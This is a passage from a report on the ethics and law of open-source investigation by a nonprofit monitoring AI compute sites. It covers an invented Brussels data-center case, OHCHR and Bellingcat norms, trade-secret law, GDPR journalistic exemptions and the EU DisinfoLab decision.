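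This standard is lower than anyone should use for a finding. According to OHCHR, international criminal courts usually require proof beyond reasonable doubt, while commissions of inquiry have mostly required only reasonable grounds to believe. Investigators could never start if they had to meet either standard first. But OHCHR also recommends that people without police powers take on a prosecutor's duty to look for exonerating as well as incriminating evidence. The analysts should therefore write down at the start what evidence would clear the operator, such as signs that the chips are an older generation or that a tenant uses the halls for ordinary cloud storage.

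### OHCHR's planning templates

OHCHR wants investigators to prepare before they go online, and it supplies templates. The one for an investigation plan has seven headings:

- objectives and planned activities, with a timeline
- a summary of the digital landscape, meaning which platforms people use and who is missing from them
- measures against the risks
- other people who may hold relevant material
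- roles, including who might have to testify
- staff, training and equipment
- where and how the team will document its work

In the invented case, the plan might fill two pages. The heading about other people is probably the most valuable, because a local newspaper or residents' group may have dated photographs of the construction. OHCHR advises that any agreement to share information be written down.

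The heading on the digital landscape needs the most adaptation. OHCHR designed it for places where, for example, women may share a relative's phone and so leave few traces online. A compute monitor would instead list the bodies that license generators, grid connections, water use and land, and record what language each register is in and how easily it can be searched. Monitors should also note which sites leave few traces. They could easily miss a campus with an indoor substation in a country without public air permits.

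A separate template covers threats. The table fills it in for the invented case.

| Part of the template | Invented answer |
|---|---|
| What needs protection | The analysts, the neighbor and the contractors; the office laptops; the archive of images; the nonprofit's reputation |
| Vulnerabilities | All four analysts can open the inbox that holds the neighbor's emails; one uses a personal LinkedIn account for research; the nonprofit can't afford a lawsuit |
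| Threats | A fake email from an image seller that steals a password; a legal demand for the names of sources; pressure on the neighbor |
| Who might act, and how likely it is | The operator's lawyers, likely after an accusation; a state that wanted to hide the campus, less likely but more capable |
| Measures | Restrict and encrypt the neighbor's emails; separate research accounts from personal ones; take legal advice before contacting the operator |

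OHCHR's template prompts investigators to consider physical, digital and psychosocial harm. Its chapter on security also covers legal, financial and reputational harm, and a monitor should add those to the form. A small nonprofit that investigates a technology company is more likely to be threatened with legal action than with violence, which is what people who investigate a militia worry about most.

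### Viewing, logging in and scraping

Anybody may look at a public web page, and doing so reveals little beyond the visitor's interest. The main argument for relying on open viewing is that a skeptical reader can repeat it. But pages disappear, and the most common mistake is to read one without saving it. For material that may end up in court, OHCHR's minimum is the web address, the page's source code and an image of the full page with the date and time. It also recommends a hash value, a string of characters computed from the file, which anyone can recompute later to check that the file hasn't changed. Saving all this for every page would waste time, so OHCHR suggests first considering whether an item is relevant and apparently reliable, whether it is likely to disappear, whether it is safe to download, and what duties come with keeping it. A company's page about its new campus is worth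 saving just because it is likely to disappear.

A page behind a login no longer counts as open if viewing it requires a member to accept a connection request or an administrator to approve an application. Logging in gives access to trade and career details that permits don't contain, but the account identifies the visitor. LinkedIn, for example, can show members who has viewed their profile, depending on the visitor's settings. If one analyst opened all 12 contractors' profiles from a personal account in one afternoon, the contractors might learn that a nonprofit was interested in them, and one might tell the operator.

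Scraping means using software to extract large amounts of data from a website. Many sites forbid it in their terms of service. OHCHR treats a breach of those terms as a breach of contract, which isn't necessarily illegal, and notes that the usual penalty is losing access to the site. It advises investigators to check whether local law goes further. In the American case *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, an appeals court found in 2022 that scraping public LinkedIn profiles probably did not violate the federal law against hacking, but later that year the trial court ruled that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement.

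Scraping is useful for official registers, which may hold thousands of permits. A program can check them all in the same way, while a person would get tired and start skipping some. Scraping also preserves documents that an authority might later take down. The argument against it is strongest for pages about people. Scraping most often goes wrong because software collects everything it finds, and OHCHR warns that investigators may then not know what kinds of information they hold. The Brussels analysts can read their twelve profiles by hand, so they have no justification for scraping LinkedIn.

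Scraping can also make it harder to be open about methods. Bellingcat has had cases where publishing its methods might have led a social media company to shut down a tool. A monitor that scrapes in breach of a site's terms may likewise have to choose between explaining its work and keeping its access. Scraping a public register with the authority's permission avoids this choice.

### Buying images and records, and requesting documents

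Buying satellite images raises few ethical problems because they show buildings and equipment, and anyone with the money can buy the same ones. However, ordering a new image reveals to the seller which place interests the buyer and when. OHCHR similarly warns that relying on an outside company for commercial software can compromise a confidential investigation, and that the company may yield to a government that wants its data. Many critics also cannot afford to check the result unless the license lets the monitor publish the image. The most common mistake is to buy only one image. At Ajman, the images were informative because the Federation of American Scientists could compare several dates with what Khazna said on each date.

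Buying records about people is much harder to defend. Nation Thailand's *Bellingcat breaks stories that newsrooms envy* (2021) describes how Christo Grozev of Bellingcat investigated the poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. He spent weeks on personal data leaked from Russia, including passenger information from more than six million flights. When the free data ran out, he paid for flight manifests and cellphone metadata that placed the suspected agents near Navalny.

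These purchases produced strong evidence about an attempted murder that the Russian state was unlikely to investigate honestly. But nobody gave the airline or the phone company consent to sell such records to the public, and paying for them rewards whoever leaked them. Bellingcat's standards forbid stealing information and paying people for statements, but neither rule clearly covers buying a file. A compute monitor should adopt a stricter rule, because nothing it investigates is as grave as an assassination attempt. The Brussels analysts should not buy phone records showing which engineers visited the campus, even if they can.

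Asking a public authority for documents is slower but raises fewer ethical problems. In the EU, a 2003 directive lets anyone request environmental information from public authorities without giving a reason, and the authority normally has a month to answer. It may refuse in order to protect commercial confidentiality, but not when the request concerns emissions into the environment. This helps with a data-center campus that has 40 diesel generators, because their reported emissions may show how often they run. The directive would help less with chip contracts, which don't concern the environment.

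A records request reveals the investigation to officials, who may consult the operator before replying, so analysts should save the public pages they need before sending one. Many requests are refused or delayed because they are too vague, for example "all documents about the campus". A request for the generators' emission reports from the past two years would be easier to answer and harder to refuse.

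### False identities

Some investigators log in under an invented identity, mainly because accounts leave a trail. Koenig describes a quintessential tension between professions over this practice. Journalists' codes often forbid them to misrepresent who they are, while human-rights researchers may adopt false identities to protect themselves, their investigation and other people.

The published guidance for open-source investigators falls between these positions. OHCHR considers false identities necessary for searching and monitoring, even though they usually breach a platform's terms. But it says investigators must not use them to reach content that a user has restricted, or to draw information out of somebody under a pretext. It warns that such conduct could break the law, invade the target's privacy and contaminate the evidence. ObSINT accepts false accounts that protect researchers, but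 says data collection should not rely on deception. Bellingcat allows researchers to disguise their identity online to expose wrongdoing, if the investigation is targeted and in the wider public interest. It tells them not to needlessly draw in or interact with people who are not targets, which implies that they may sometimes interact with targets.

A false account always deceives the platform, so ObSINT's rule makes sense only if it refers to deceiving people. A workable test is whether the person would have shown the investigator the same thing if the investigator had used their real name. If a contractor's profile is visible to every member, reading it from a false account hides who the reader is but does not change what the contractor has agreed to reveal. But if the contractor accepts a connection request from an analyst posing as a recruiter, the contractor has been deceived into revealing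 something.

Newsrooms can reasonably object even to passive use of invented personas, because readers who learn that a reporter keeps them may wonder what else the reporter has invented. Human-rights researchers can answer that a militia may track down anyone who views its members' pages under their own name, and may punish local people who help the researchers. That argument is weaker for most compute monitors because they face less danger. An American or European operator that notices an analyst will probably call its lawyers, and credibility with such companies is one of a monitor's few assets.

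Compute monitors should therefore treat false identities as an exception. They could start by browsing without logging in, from a connection that does not identify the office. If they need an account, one that belongs openly to the nonprofit is usually enough. They should create a false identity only when the threat assessment identifies a specific danger, such as a state that might retaliate against a local colleague, and they should use it only to read. OHCHR also tells investigators never to use a real person's photograph, telephone number or email address for a false account, and to record how they created and used the account so that they can explain it in court.

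Even on a careful team, an analyst might answer a friendly message sent to an invented persona, to avoid seeming suspicious, and within a week be interviewing a source who doesn't know who is asking. A written rule that analysts never reply from such accounts would prevent this. Bellingcat sends dilemmas to a staff ethics committee and logs the decisions as precedents. Even a team of four could keep such a log.

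### Leaked files and the floor plan

OHCHR tolerates the use of leaked files that are already public, but not using them to gain further access. An investigator who uses a password from a leaked dataset to open a restricted system, or who gets in by deceiving an employee, has gained unauthorized access. Reading a stolen document that is already public is different, and Navalny's case shows what such material can reveal. The arguments against using it are that doing so encourages theft and exposes people who did nothing wrong, and that the material can be fake. Investigators tend to underrate the risk of forgery because a secret document seems more trustworthy than a press release. A convincing fake floor plan, for example, would be a very effective way to discredit the Brussels nonprofit.

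The analysts can test the plan without publishing it. If it shows eight server halls but the roof in the satellite image has room for only four, the plan is fake or describes another site. If the two match, the analysts can cite the image instead. They also have a legal reason to use the plan only in this way.

Under the EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive, information is a trade secret if it is not generally known or readily accessible to people in the relevant field, has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A floor plan that shows how an operator arranges its racks and cooling might qualify. Posting it on a forum does not automatically end the protection, since a competitor may never have seen the post. A person who acquires, uses or discloses a trade secret can be liable if they knew, or should have known, that it came from someone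 who disclosed it unlawfully. The analysts know that the owner never consented to the post, so they would find it hard to argue that they did not know.

Under two of the directive's exceptions, a court must dismiss the owner's claim if the defendant was either exercising the right to freedom of expression and information or revealing misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity in order to protect the general public interest.

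The wrongdoing exception depends on details that the analysts may not have. If the imagined agreement binds only governments, the operator may not have broken any rule by saying nothing, although "misconduct" is broader than illegality. And if the campus was under the threshold, the analysts would have revealed a company's secret but no wrongdoing. The exception for freedom of expression is broader. The European Court of Human Rights has accepted that an NGO can act as a public watchdog much as the press does, which should help the nonprofit. But a judge would probably ask whether the public needed to see the drawing itself or only the conclusion. Reporting that the site had room for a certain number of chips would be much easier to defend than publishing the whole plan, with its guard posts and cable routes.

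Copyright is a separate obstacle because the architect may own the rights to the drawing. OHCHR points out that permission from the person who uploaded a file is usually not enough, because the creator has to consent. Some countries have exceptions for journalism and similar purposes, but these are often narrow.

Trade-secret law could in principle apply to photographs too. In *DuPont v. Christopher* (1970), an undisclosed client had hired two photographers to photograph an unfinished DuPont chemical plant from an airplane. They had broken no aviation law, but an American appeals court held that, under Texas law, this was an improper way to discover DuPont's secret process.

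The photographers worked for a client they would not name, and DuPont's process was visible only because the roof was not yet on. By contrast, a data center's fans and generators stand outdoors permanently, and a monitor that publishes its estimates isn't stealing a process for a competitor. The EU directive treats independent discovery as a lawful way to learn a secret, so the nonprofit could probably estimate the campus's capacity from cooling units and a public permit without liability, even if the operator regarded the figure as confidential. But a monitor that photographs open halls during construction, or sells what it learns to a rival, would be closer to what the photographers did.

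### Contact with people

OHCHR's Berkeley Protocol treats conversations as closed sources and excludes them from its scope. This keeps the record verifiable, because readers can't check a private conversation the way they can check a web page. However, monitors need such conversations to learn about chips.

People outside the company can be wrong, and insiders may have signed confidentiality agreements or have reasons to mislead. Bellingcat requires its researchers to be as clear as possible with sources about who they are, whom they work for and what they intend, and it does not pay for statements. ObSINT adds that investigators who combine interviews with open sources should state which sources support each conclusion and how far they have verified what people told them.

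Investigators often go from viewing public material to interviewing someone without noticing. An analyst reads a contractor's public post about liquid cooling, which is open viewing, then asks in a comment which chips it was for. The comment begins an interview, but the contractor doesn't know that the answer may be used in a report about an undeclared site. The analyst should instead write privately, give their real name and purpose, and log the reply as closed source information.

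The case is easier because the neighbor approached the nonprofit without being asked for the photographs. If the analysts then asked for a picture of the other side of the building, the neighbor would become their helper, and the analysts would share responsibility for what happened next.

### Protecting staff and local helpers

OHCHR holds that online investigators have an ethical and sometimes legal duty of care to people their work could put in physical danger. The duty covers people they may never meet. Bellingcat gives the example of a Ukrainian civilian who films a Russian convoy from inside an apartment in occupied territory and could face reprisals.

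The neighbor in Brussels's file is in far less danger, but may still face an angry employer, a dispute with the operator or harassment online. Before asking for anything more, the analysts should explain what they might publish and warn that the camera angle alone could identify the house. They should accept a refusal without argument, store the photographs separately from the neighbor's name, and never ask for a picture that would require trespassing. If they later need a photograph from the ground, an analyst can take it from a public road and bear the risk.

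Helpers can face much greater risks abroad. Monitors can improve thin coverage outside the United States by working with local researchers who can read the registers and visit the sites. But in some countries, photographing an industrial or government facility can lead to arrest, and a foreign organization can offer little help afterwards. A monitor should let local colleagues decide whether a visit is safe, accept a less precise estimate if they decline, and offer to leave their names out of the report. It should not use payment to persuade anyone to take a risk they would otherwise refuse.

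Staff need protection mainly from surveillance and legal threats. OHCHR advises investigators to keep work and personal accounts and devices separate, avoid public Wi-Fi, and hide their connection where this is lawful. It also advises them to vary their sources and search patterns, because someone who visits the same site at the same hour every day is easier to identify and to target with a deceptive email. Some countries and websites block private connections or treat them as suspicious, so the analysts should not assume that using one makes them invisible.

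OHCHR devotes several pages to the distress of watching violent footage and suggests measures such as turning off the sound and working in pairs. Few people who study cooling equipment will need this advice, but they may face harassment after publication, particularly if they have accused a popular company or a government. ObSINT recommends regular assessments of the risks to staff, including risks to mental health, and a policy that lets staff raise concerns about the organization's own conduct. The policy matters in a small group, where an analyst who thinks a colleague has gone too far may have nobody else to tell.

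### What monitors should keep, adapt and replace

Compute monitors should keep the bans on using leaked passwords, getting past access controls and questioning people under a false name. These bans apply whether the subject is a person or a building. Monitors have an extra reason to respect them, because companies and governments will contest estimates they dislike, and evidence obtained by these means would give them an easy objection.

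Two other norms need adapting. OHCHR prefers that investigators collect items by hand, but monitors can scrape official documents about buildings where the terms allow it. OHCHR also considers false identities necessary for online searching, which suits investigators whose targets may retaliate with violence. Monitors should avoid false identities unless there is a specific danger.

Monitors should justify watching sites with a written question rather than alleged wrongdoing, and should use the mismatch test to justify any closer study of an operator. They also need rules for interviews, which OHCHR's manual does not cover. Bellingcat's standards provide most of these rules, but a monitor would have to add one about confidentiality agreements, because an engineer who names the chips may be risking their job to correct a single figure in the monitor's data.

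## When data-protection law applies to public information

The GDPR applies to information about identifiable living people and has no general exception for information that is already public. An analyst who copies a job title from a public LinkedIn profile into a spreadsheet is therefore processing personal data. In 2022, Belgium's data-protection authority applied the GDPR to public tweets in a decision against the Brussels NGO EU DisinfoLab.

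The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) does not cover data about companies and other legal persons, such as their names, legal forms and contact details, according to its recitals, or explanatory paragraphs. Most of what a compute monitor collects, such as megawatts, cooling units and the operator's name, is therefore not covered. But a monitor can hardly avoid collecting some personal data, because people's names and faces appear in records about buildings.

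### Personal data in a file about a building

Under the GDPR, a person is identifiable if the holder of the data or someone else is reasonably likely to have the means to identify them, given the cost, time and available technology. If the nonprofit replaces a contractor's name with a code but keeps the list of names, the GDPR still covers the data. The table sorts the material in the invented case.

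| Material | Personal data? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | No | They show buildings and vehicles, but not faces or number plates |
| Air permit | In small part | The generators and the operator are company data; the name and signature of the person who signed are personal |
| 12 LinkedIn profiles | Yes | Each describes a named person |
| Floor plan | In small part | The drawing shows a building, but it may carry the architect's name, and a username may identify whoever posted it |
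| Faces in the neighbor's photographs | Yes, if anyone could recognize the person | A colleague or a face-search tool could supply the name |
| Number plates | Yes, in practice | An official register links each plate to a person or company, even if the analysts can't search it |
| The neighbor's emails | Yes | They contain a name and an address, and the photographs may give away the house |

The permit is the easiest item to get wrong. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) confirmed in 2025 that the name, signature and contact details of someone who acts for a company are personal data. The analysts can black out the signatory's details in the copy they publish and still use all the permit's information about the generators. They should also check whether any of the 12 contractors is a sole trader, because a sole trader's business records are personal data too.

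### Who has to comply

The legal duties fall on the controller, the person or organization that decides why and how to process the data. In the invented case, that is the nonprofit. Because it works from Brussels, the GDPR covers all its processing, wherever the servers are and whatever the nationality of the people concerned. A contractor who lives in India has the same protection as one who lives near the campus.

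A group with no base in the EU is subject to the GDPR if it offers goods or services to people there, or monitors their behavior there. Having a website that Europeans can open does not by itself count as offering them a service, though pricing a subscription in euros might. The GDPR's recitals give tracking people online and building profiles of them as an example of monitoring. An American group that counts cooling units on a European campus is not monitoring anyone's behavior. If it followed 12 engineers' posts for months to work out when the chips arrived, it probably would be. Reading one profile once is less certain, but the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, has advised that not every online collection of data counts as monitoring.

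Volunteers do much of this work, and the GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activity. Erdos (2019), in *European Data Protection and Freedom of Expression After Buivids*, traces the limit of this exception to the CJEU's 2003 *Lindqvist* ruling, in which the court refused to apply it where an indefinite number of people could see the data. A hobbyist may therefore keep a private album of data centers and the people who work there, but needs a legal justification for adding those people to a public map.

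### The legitimate-interests test, applied to the 12 profiles

Every use of personal data needs one of the six lawful grounds in Article 6. Consent would work poorly for the analysts because asking the contractors would probably alert the operator, and anyone who agreed could later withdraw. A private nonprofit normally can't rely on the ground for tasks in the public interest, however valuable its work, because the task needs a basis in law.

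That leaves Article 6(1)(f), legitimate interests. Regulators and courts generally assess investigative journalists under this ground too, according to the Civil Liberties Union for Europe's *Third-Party Intervention, Mediarey Hungary Services Zrt. against Hungary*, a brief that seven NGOs submitted to the European Court of Human Rights in 2026. The processing must serve a legitimate interest of the controller or a third party (purpose), be necessary for that interest (necessity), and not be overridden by the interests or fundamental rights of the person concerned (balance).

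Suppose a new satellite image of the invented campus gives the analysts good reason to study the operator more closely. The profiles are then worth considering.

**Purpose.** The interest must be lawful, specific and real when the data is processed. Finding out whether a campus exceeds a declaration threshold meets that standard, and the nonprofit's public-interest statement already records that interest. Collecting the names of AI engineers in case they become useful would not meet it.

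Under the necessity test, the analysts must ask whether they could reach the same result reasonably well with less intrusion. They could for the size of the site, because the images and the permit are better evidence. But the profiles might add evidence about the type of chip. If three contractors mention liquid cooling for AI servers and the other nine only list the campus as a workplace, the nine profiles fail the test and the analysts should not keep them. From the three relevant profiles, they need the statement, its date and the contractor's trade, but not photographs, schools or lists of contacts.

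**Balance.** The contractors published these details themselves, and a job description is not intimate. But they posted it to find work, probably without expecting it to support an accusation against a client, and they could lose contracts if it were used that way. The law therefore probably allows the analysts to read the three profiles and keep short notes under restricted access, but not to publish names or quotations that a search could trace to the contractors. The balance would be different for a chief executive who had publicly denied that the campus housed AI chips, because that person chose to take part in the debate.

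Legitimate interests may also cover an attempt to contact a contractor. On October 16, 2026, France's regulator published guidance on working out someone's work email address from a name and employer found online. According to *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin, organizations may rely on legitimate interests to do this if they have a genuine reason to contact the person and meet further conditions. The guidance covers purposes such as marketing to businesses, and an honest question about a matter of public interest seems at least as easy to justify.

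### Sensitive data that people have made public

Article 9 prohibits processing special categories of data unless an exception applies. These categories are data revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade-union membership; genetic data; biometric data used to identify someone; and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. One exception covers data that the person has "manifestly made public".

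The CJEU read those words narrowly in a 2023 ruling on Meta. The person must have intended, explicitly and by a clear affirmative action, to make the data accessible to the general public. A contractor whose open profile says they are a union representative has arguably done so, but one whose membership appears only in a colleague's post or a leaked membership list has not. Even when the exception applies, the analysts still need a legal ground under Article 6. Union membership is irrelevant to tracking chips, so they should leave it out of their notes.

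Compute monitors are more likely to create sensitive data by accident. An ordinary photograph of a face becomes biometric data only when software processes it to identify the person. If an analyst uploaded the neighbor's photographs to a face-search website, the nonprofit would be processing special-category data about passers-by who had made nothing public. A monitor does not need facial recognition and should ban it.

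Article 10 separately restricts data about criminal convictions and offences, which only public authorities may process unless EU or national law authorizes others to do so with safeguards. If the analysts wrote that the permit's signatory had committed a crime by concealing the site, they would need such authorization or a journalism exemption, but they would need neither for a finding about the company.

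### How the courts define journalism

Article 85 of the GDPR requires each EU country to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression. Where necessary, countries must provide exemptions from most of the regulation for journalism and for academic, artistic and literary expression. The GDPR doesn't define journalism, so courts have defined it in a series of cases.

*Satamedia* concerned two Finnish companies that collected public tax records on about 1.2 million people, printed them in a newspaper and sold them by text message. In 2008 the CJEU held that an activity can be journalistic if its sole object is to disclose information, opinions or ideas to the public, whatever the medium and even if it makes a profit. But, as Erdos notes, it held that any exemption must go no further than strictly necessary.

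The Finnish courts then decided that publication on this scale was not journalism. The companies complained to the European Court of Human Rights, a separate court that applies the European Convention on Human Rights. In *Satakunnan* (2017), it found that Finland had not violated their freedom of expression. The public's interest in access to tax records did not justify distributing them in bulk without analysis. A monitor that scraped thousands of permits and published them unedited, including the signatories' names, would be taking a similar risk.

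Sergejs Buivids filmed police officers taking his statement at a Latvian police station and posted the video online. In *Buivids* (2019), the CJEU ruled that this could be journalism even though he was not a journalist, but left the Latvian court to decide whether his sole object was to inform the public. According to Cuatrecasas, a Spanish law firm, the CJEU told national courts to weigh factors including the contribution to a debate of public interest, the earlier conduct of the person the information is about, how the publisher obtained the information, whether it is true, and what the publisher did to limit the intrusion.

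The most recent ruling is stricter. The CJEU's *ND v Legal Newsdesk Sweden AB* (2026) concerned Lexbase, a Swedish database in which anyone can look up criminal judgments for a fee. A man convicted in 2011 had asked the company to erase his data, and his judgment stayed online until February 2024. The CJEU held on July 9, 2026 that processing has a journalistic purpose only if:

- it aims to disclose information, opinions or ideas to the public
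- the publisher edits or adapts the material, or at least follows an editorial policy
- the publisher has verified the factual claims
- the work complies with ethical rules and codes of conduct

Lexbase appeared to fail, although the Swedish court has to check the facts. Charging a fee was not in itself an obstacle.

Under the ruling, the exemption can also cover the research needed for a publication and material that the publisher collects but decides not to use. If the nonprofit qualifies, the exemption could also cover its notes on a profile that never appears in the report.

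The ethics condition makes the choice of a code a legal matter. At one point in its reasoning, the CJEU refers to ethical rules and codes in general, but its formal answer to the Swedish court specifies those "of the profession of journalist". A nonprofit that had adopted only Open Nuclear Network's code might have to argue that a code for nuclear analysts is close enough. Also committing to its national press council's code would be safer. It is unclear how the condition would apply to someone like Buivids, who had no code, and the CJEU did not say that it was departing from the earlier case.

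### Why the exemption differs by country

Article 85 leaves the details to national law, and Verfassungsblog's *The GDPR’s Journalistic Exemption and its Side Effects* (2023) compares the results. Italy limited the exemption to professional journalists. Austria limited it to media companies, media services and their employees, though its Constitutional Court struck down the blanket form of the exemption. The High Court in London accepted in 2014 that a nonprofit's work could qualify. Sweden went furthest, letting constitutional protection displace the GDPR entirely for certified databases such as Lexbase. The CJEU has ruled out such exemptions for work outside the four kinds of expression in Article 85. It also held that countries can't take away people's right to complain to a regulator, go to court or claim compensation under the GDPR.

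The scope of the exemption varies between countries, as does the list of people who may use it. In Germany, according to the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, most of the GDPR does not apply to journalistic work, but publishers must keep the data secure and use them only for journalism. Polish law lists the GDPR articles that do not apply to preparing press material. The list includes Article 6, which requires a lawful ground for processing personal data, so Polish reporters do not need one for this work. Hungarian law contains no exemption, and courts there must balance data protection against freedom of expression in every case.

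The invented nonprofit would normally be subject to Belgian law, even if the campus is in another EU country, because under the recitals, the law that governs the controller applies. Belgium's 2018 data-protection act suits it well and covers anyone who collects or publishes material to inform the public and adopts rules of journalistic ethics, without requiring a press card. The act removes the duty to notify people that an organization holds data about them, the right of access, and the restrictions on special categories of data and data about criminal offences. But Article 6 still applies, so the analysts would have to apply the legitimate-interests test to the 12 profiles.

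A think tank can also point out that the European Court of Human Rights has accepted NGOs as public watchdogs. That argument is strongest in countries where the law defines journalism by its purpose. In a country that reserves the journalism exemption for registered journalists, a monitor could work with a newspaper, which would then have to make its own editorial decisions about the material.

### Research rules, Britain and the United States

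Many compute monitors would call themselves researchers. Article 89 and related provisions relax some duties for scientific research and statistics, provided that researchers use safeguards such as minimizing and pseudonymizing the data. Researchers may reuse data collected for another purpose and keep it longer, and national law may limit people's rights of access and objection where these would seriously impair the research. Researchers still need a separate lawful ground for processing the data. The research provisions suit a study of how many technicians a typical data center employs much better than a report about one campus, in which readers might recognize an individual. Article 85's protection for academic expression is broader, but courts have given less guidance on it than on journalism.

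The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in modified form after leaving the EU. Its Data Protection Act 2018 can exempt a publisher from a rule when the publisher is processing data for journalism or academic work intended for publication. The publisher must reasonably believe that publication would be in the public interest and that complying with the rule would be incompatible with the journalism or academic work. It must also take account of relevant codes, including the BBC's guidelines, and must still keep the data secure. The British exemption is easier for a monitor to plan around because it depends on beliefs that the monitor can document beforehand.

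The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR. Federal privacy statutes cover particular sectors, such as health care and credit reporting. California's privacy law applies mainly to larger for-profit businesses and excludes much publicly available information. An American nonprofit could therefore usually store the LinkedIn profiles of contractors at a site in Texas without applying anything like the GDPR's legitimate-interests test, and the contractors would depend largely on the nonprofit's own code of ethics for protection.

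### GDPR complaints against reporters

The GDPR can also be used to pressure investigators. After the Romanian investigative group RISE Project published documents implicating a senior politician, the country's data-protection authority ordered it to disclose how it had obtained them or face a penalty of up to 20 million euros. According to Jansen Reventlow's *Can the GDPR and Freedom of Expression Coexist?* (2020), the European Commission warned Romania not to abuse the law, and the case was still open when she wrote. A similar order to the nonprofit in the invented case would threaten the neighbor.

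*Mediarey v. Hungary*, which has reached the Strasbourg court, concerns a journalist's list of the richest Hungarians and how far data protection may restrict such reporting. The Civil Liberties Union for Europe and its partners argue that the GDPR attracts powerful claimants because they can dispute the legal basis for using their data without contesting whether the article is true. The publisher has to prove that the processing was lawful, sometimes before a regulator and a court at once. Their brief is advocacy, and the figures it cites are modest. A 2025 survey of abusive lawsuits against critics recorded 15 cases that relied on the GDPR. The brief also describes a Polish case in which the exemption worked. The head of the state broadcaster complained about a report that he had traveled abroad after testing positive for COVID-19, and the regulator refused to intervene.

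The GDPR does not protect companies, so a data-center company can't bring such a claim over data about itself, but its directors, its contractors and the person who signed its permit can. Naming fewer people in a report reduces the number of potential claimants, so monitors have a selfish reason to minimize personal data.

### The pending amendments

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposed narrowing the definition of personal data, so that information would not count as personal for an organization without reasonable means of identifying the person. The EU's data-protection authorities opposed this change in a joint opinion of February 10, 2026, and Lexgo's *The Digital Omnibus GDPR update* calls it a red line for them. On October 21, 2026, the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, agreed on a position that keeps the present definition.

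The Council would add an article on pseudonymized data. The same data could be personal for the organization that holds the key but not for an independent recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The Council also wants a common definition of scientific research, with some exemptions. In late November, the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin reported that negotiations could not begin until the European Parliament adopted its position.

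If these changes became law, the nonprofit could more easily share coded notes with another research group. The changes would help less with a published report, because colleagues might recognize the contractors from a few details. The reported changes would not amend Article 85, so national rules on journalism would still differ.

### Whether a compute monitor could rely on the exemption

A compute-monitoring group could probably rely on the journalistic exemption for material it gathers to publish, in Belgium and in other countries that define journalism by its purpose. It would have to show that it writes for the public, verifies its claims before publication and has committed to a journalistic code, and that someone with editorial responsibility selects and edits the material. It should be able to prove this with dated records, such as the public-interest statement, the checks on each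 figure and the decision to leave out the contractors' names. It would also have to explain why obeying a given GDPR rule would have obstructed the work. For example, telling the contractors about the file at the start might have tipped off the operator.

The exemption would not cover everything the group does. A confidential briefing for a government, a report for a single paying client and a list of donors have no journalistic purpose. The analysts in the invented case may well want to send their evidence to the body that oversees the imagined agreement. If they did so without publishing, they would need to assess the transfer under the ordinary rules. The simplest way to comply would be to send the images and the permit without the profiles.

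## Handling personal data: the EU DisinfoLab case and the duties it shows

A publisher that qualifies for the journalistic exemption must still meet several GDPR duties. The best-documented example among open-source investigators is the case of EU DisinfoLab, a Belgian nonprofit that studies disinformation.

In July 2018, Le Monde reported on the conduct of Alexandre Benalla, an aide to the French president, and Twitter filled with posts about him. EU DisinfoLab wanted to know whether ordinary partisans were producing this volume or disinformation was inflating it. Nicolas Vanderbiest, a university researcher who had co-founded the group and worked for it unpaid, did most of the analysis. The study drew on about 55,000 Twitter accounts and sorted more than 3,300 of them into four political communities. One community included some false positives, by the study's own account. The study also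 revisited earlier work on users who seemed close to the Russian outlets Russia Today and Sputnik.

Critics demanded the data before the study was published. On August 5, Vanderbiest posted two spreadsheets through his own company's Dropbox account without asking EU DisinfoLab. Two days later the NGO posted files of its own, and on August 8 it published the study. In it, the NGO offered the raw data only to interested researchers and accredited journalists, but by then anyone with the links could download it. Some account names were people's real first and last names, and some profile descriptions mentioned religion, politics or sexual orientation. One file labeled identifiable accounts as pro-Russian.

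The CNIL, France's data-protection regulator, received 236 complaints and requests for information within weeks and sent a summary to its Belgian counterpart, the Autorité de protection des données, which led the case. On January 27, 2022, in *Décision quant au fond 13/2022* (2022), the Belgian authority fined EU DisinfoLab 2,700 euros and Vanderbiest 1,200 euros, and reprimanded both. Its draft decision had proposed only a warning and a reprimand, but the CNIL objected that the number of complaints and the sensitivity of the data called for a fine.

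### What journalism excused

The Belgian authority treated the study and the raw files separately. It accepted that the study could count as journalism. EU DisinfoLab followed no journalistic code, but Belgian law did not yet require one.

| Duty | Did journalism excuse it for the study? | The authority's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Tell each person beforehand | Yes | Notice could have jeopardized the study and its publication |
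| Assess the impact on people beforehand | No | A journalist may delay showing the assessment to the authority, but still has to write it |
| Sign contracts with companies that process data on the publisher's behalf | No | Neither the GDPR nor Belgian law makes an exception for journalists |
| Keep a record of processing | No | A journalist has to be able to produce it after publication |
| Secure the data and report breaches | No | EU DisinfoLab had not kept the files in a secure place under its own control |

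The authority dropped the charges over contracts and the record because the GDPR had applied for only two months at the time, so a monitor could not expect the same leniency now.

EU DisinfoLab also claimed the exemption for scientific research and failed, largely because of missing paperwork. It had no record of processing and no public privacy notice. Five press interviews had announced the study, but the authority did not accept them as a substitute. The authority expects more openness from researchers than from reporters. A reporter may cite Visibrain, the software that collected the tweets, without explaining how it handles data, but a researcher should describe how the data were collected and how far they were pseudonymized. Compute monitors who call themselves researchers would therefore take on more paperwork.

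The authority refused the journalistic exemption altogether for the raw files. It held that a publisher must weigh the public interest against privacy for each person whose data it publishes. Nobody could have done that for so many accounts in the short time between deciding to publish and publishing. On this reasoning, a publisher can hardly ever release personal data in bulk as journalism unless the file is small enough for someone to read every row.

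### Showing the data and protecting the people in it

EU DisinfoLab posted the files so that others could check its work, and ObSINT and Bellingcat also want investigators to make such checks possible. The authority accepted that inviting a debate about sources and defending one's reputation against attacks are legitimate purposes.

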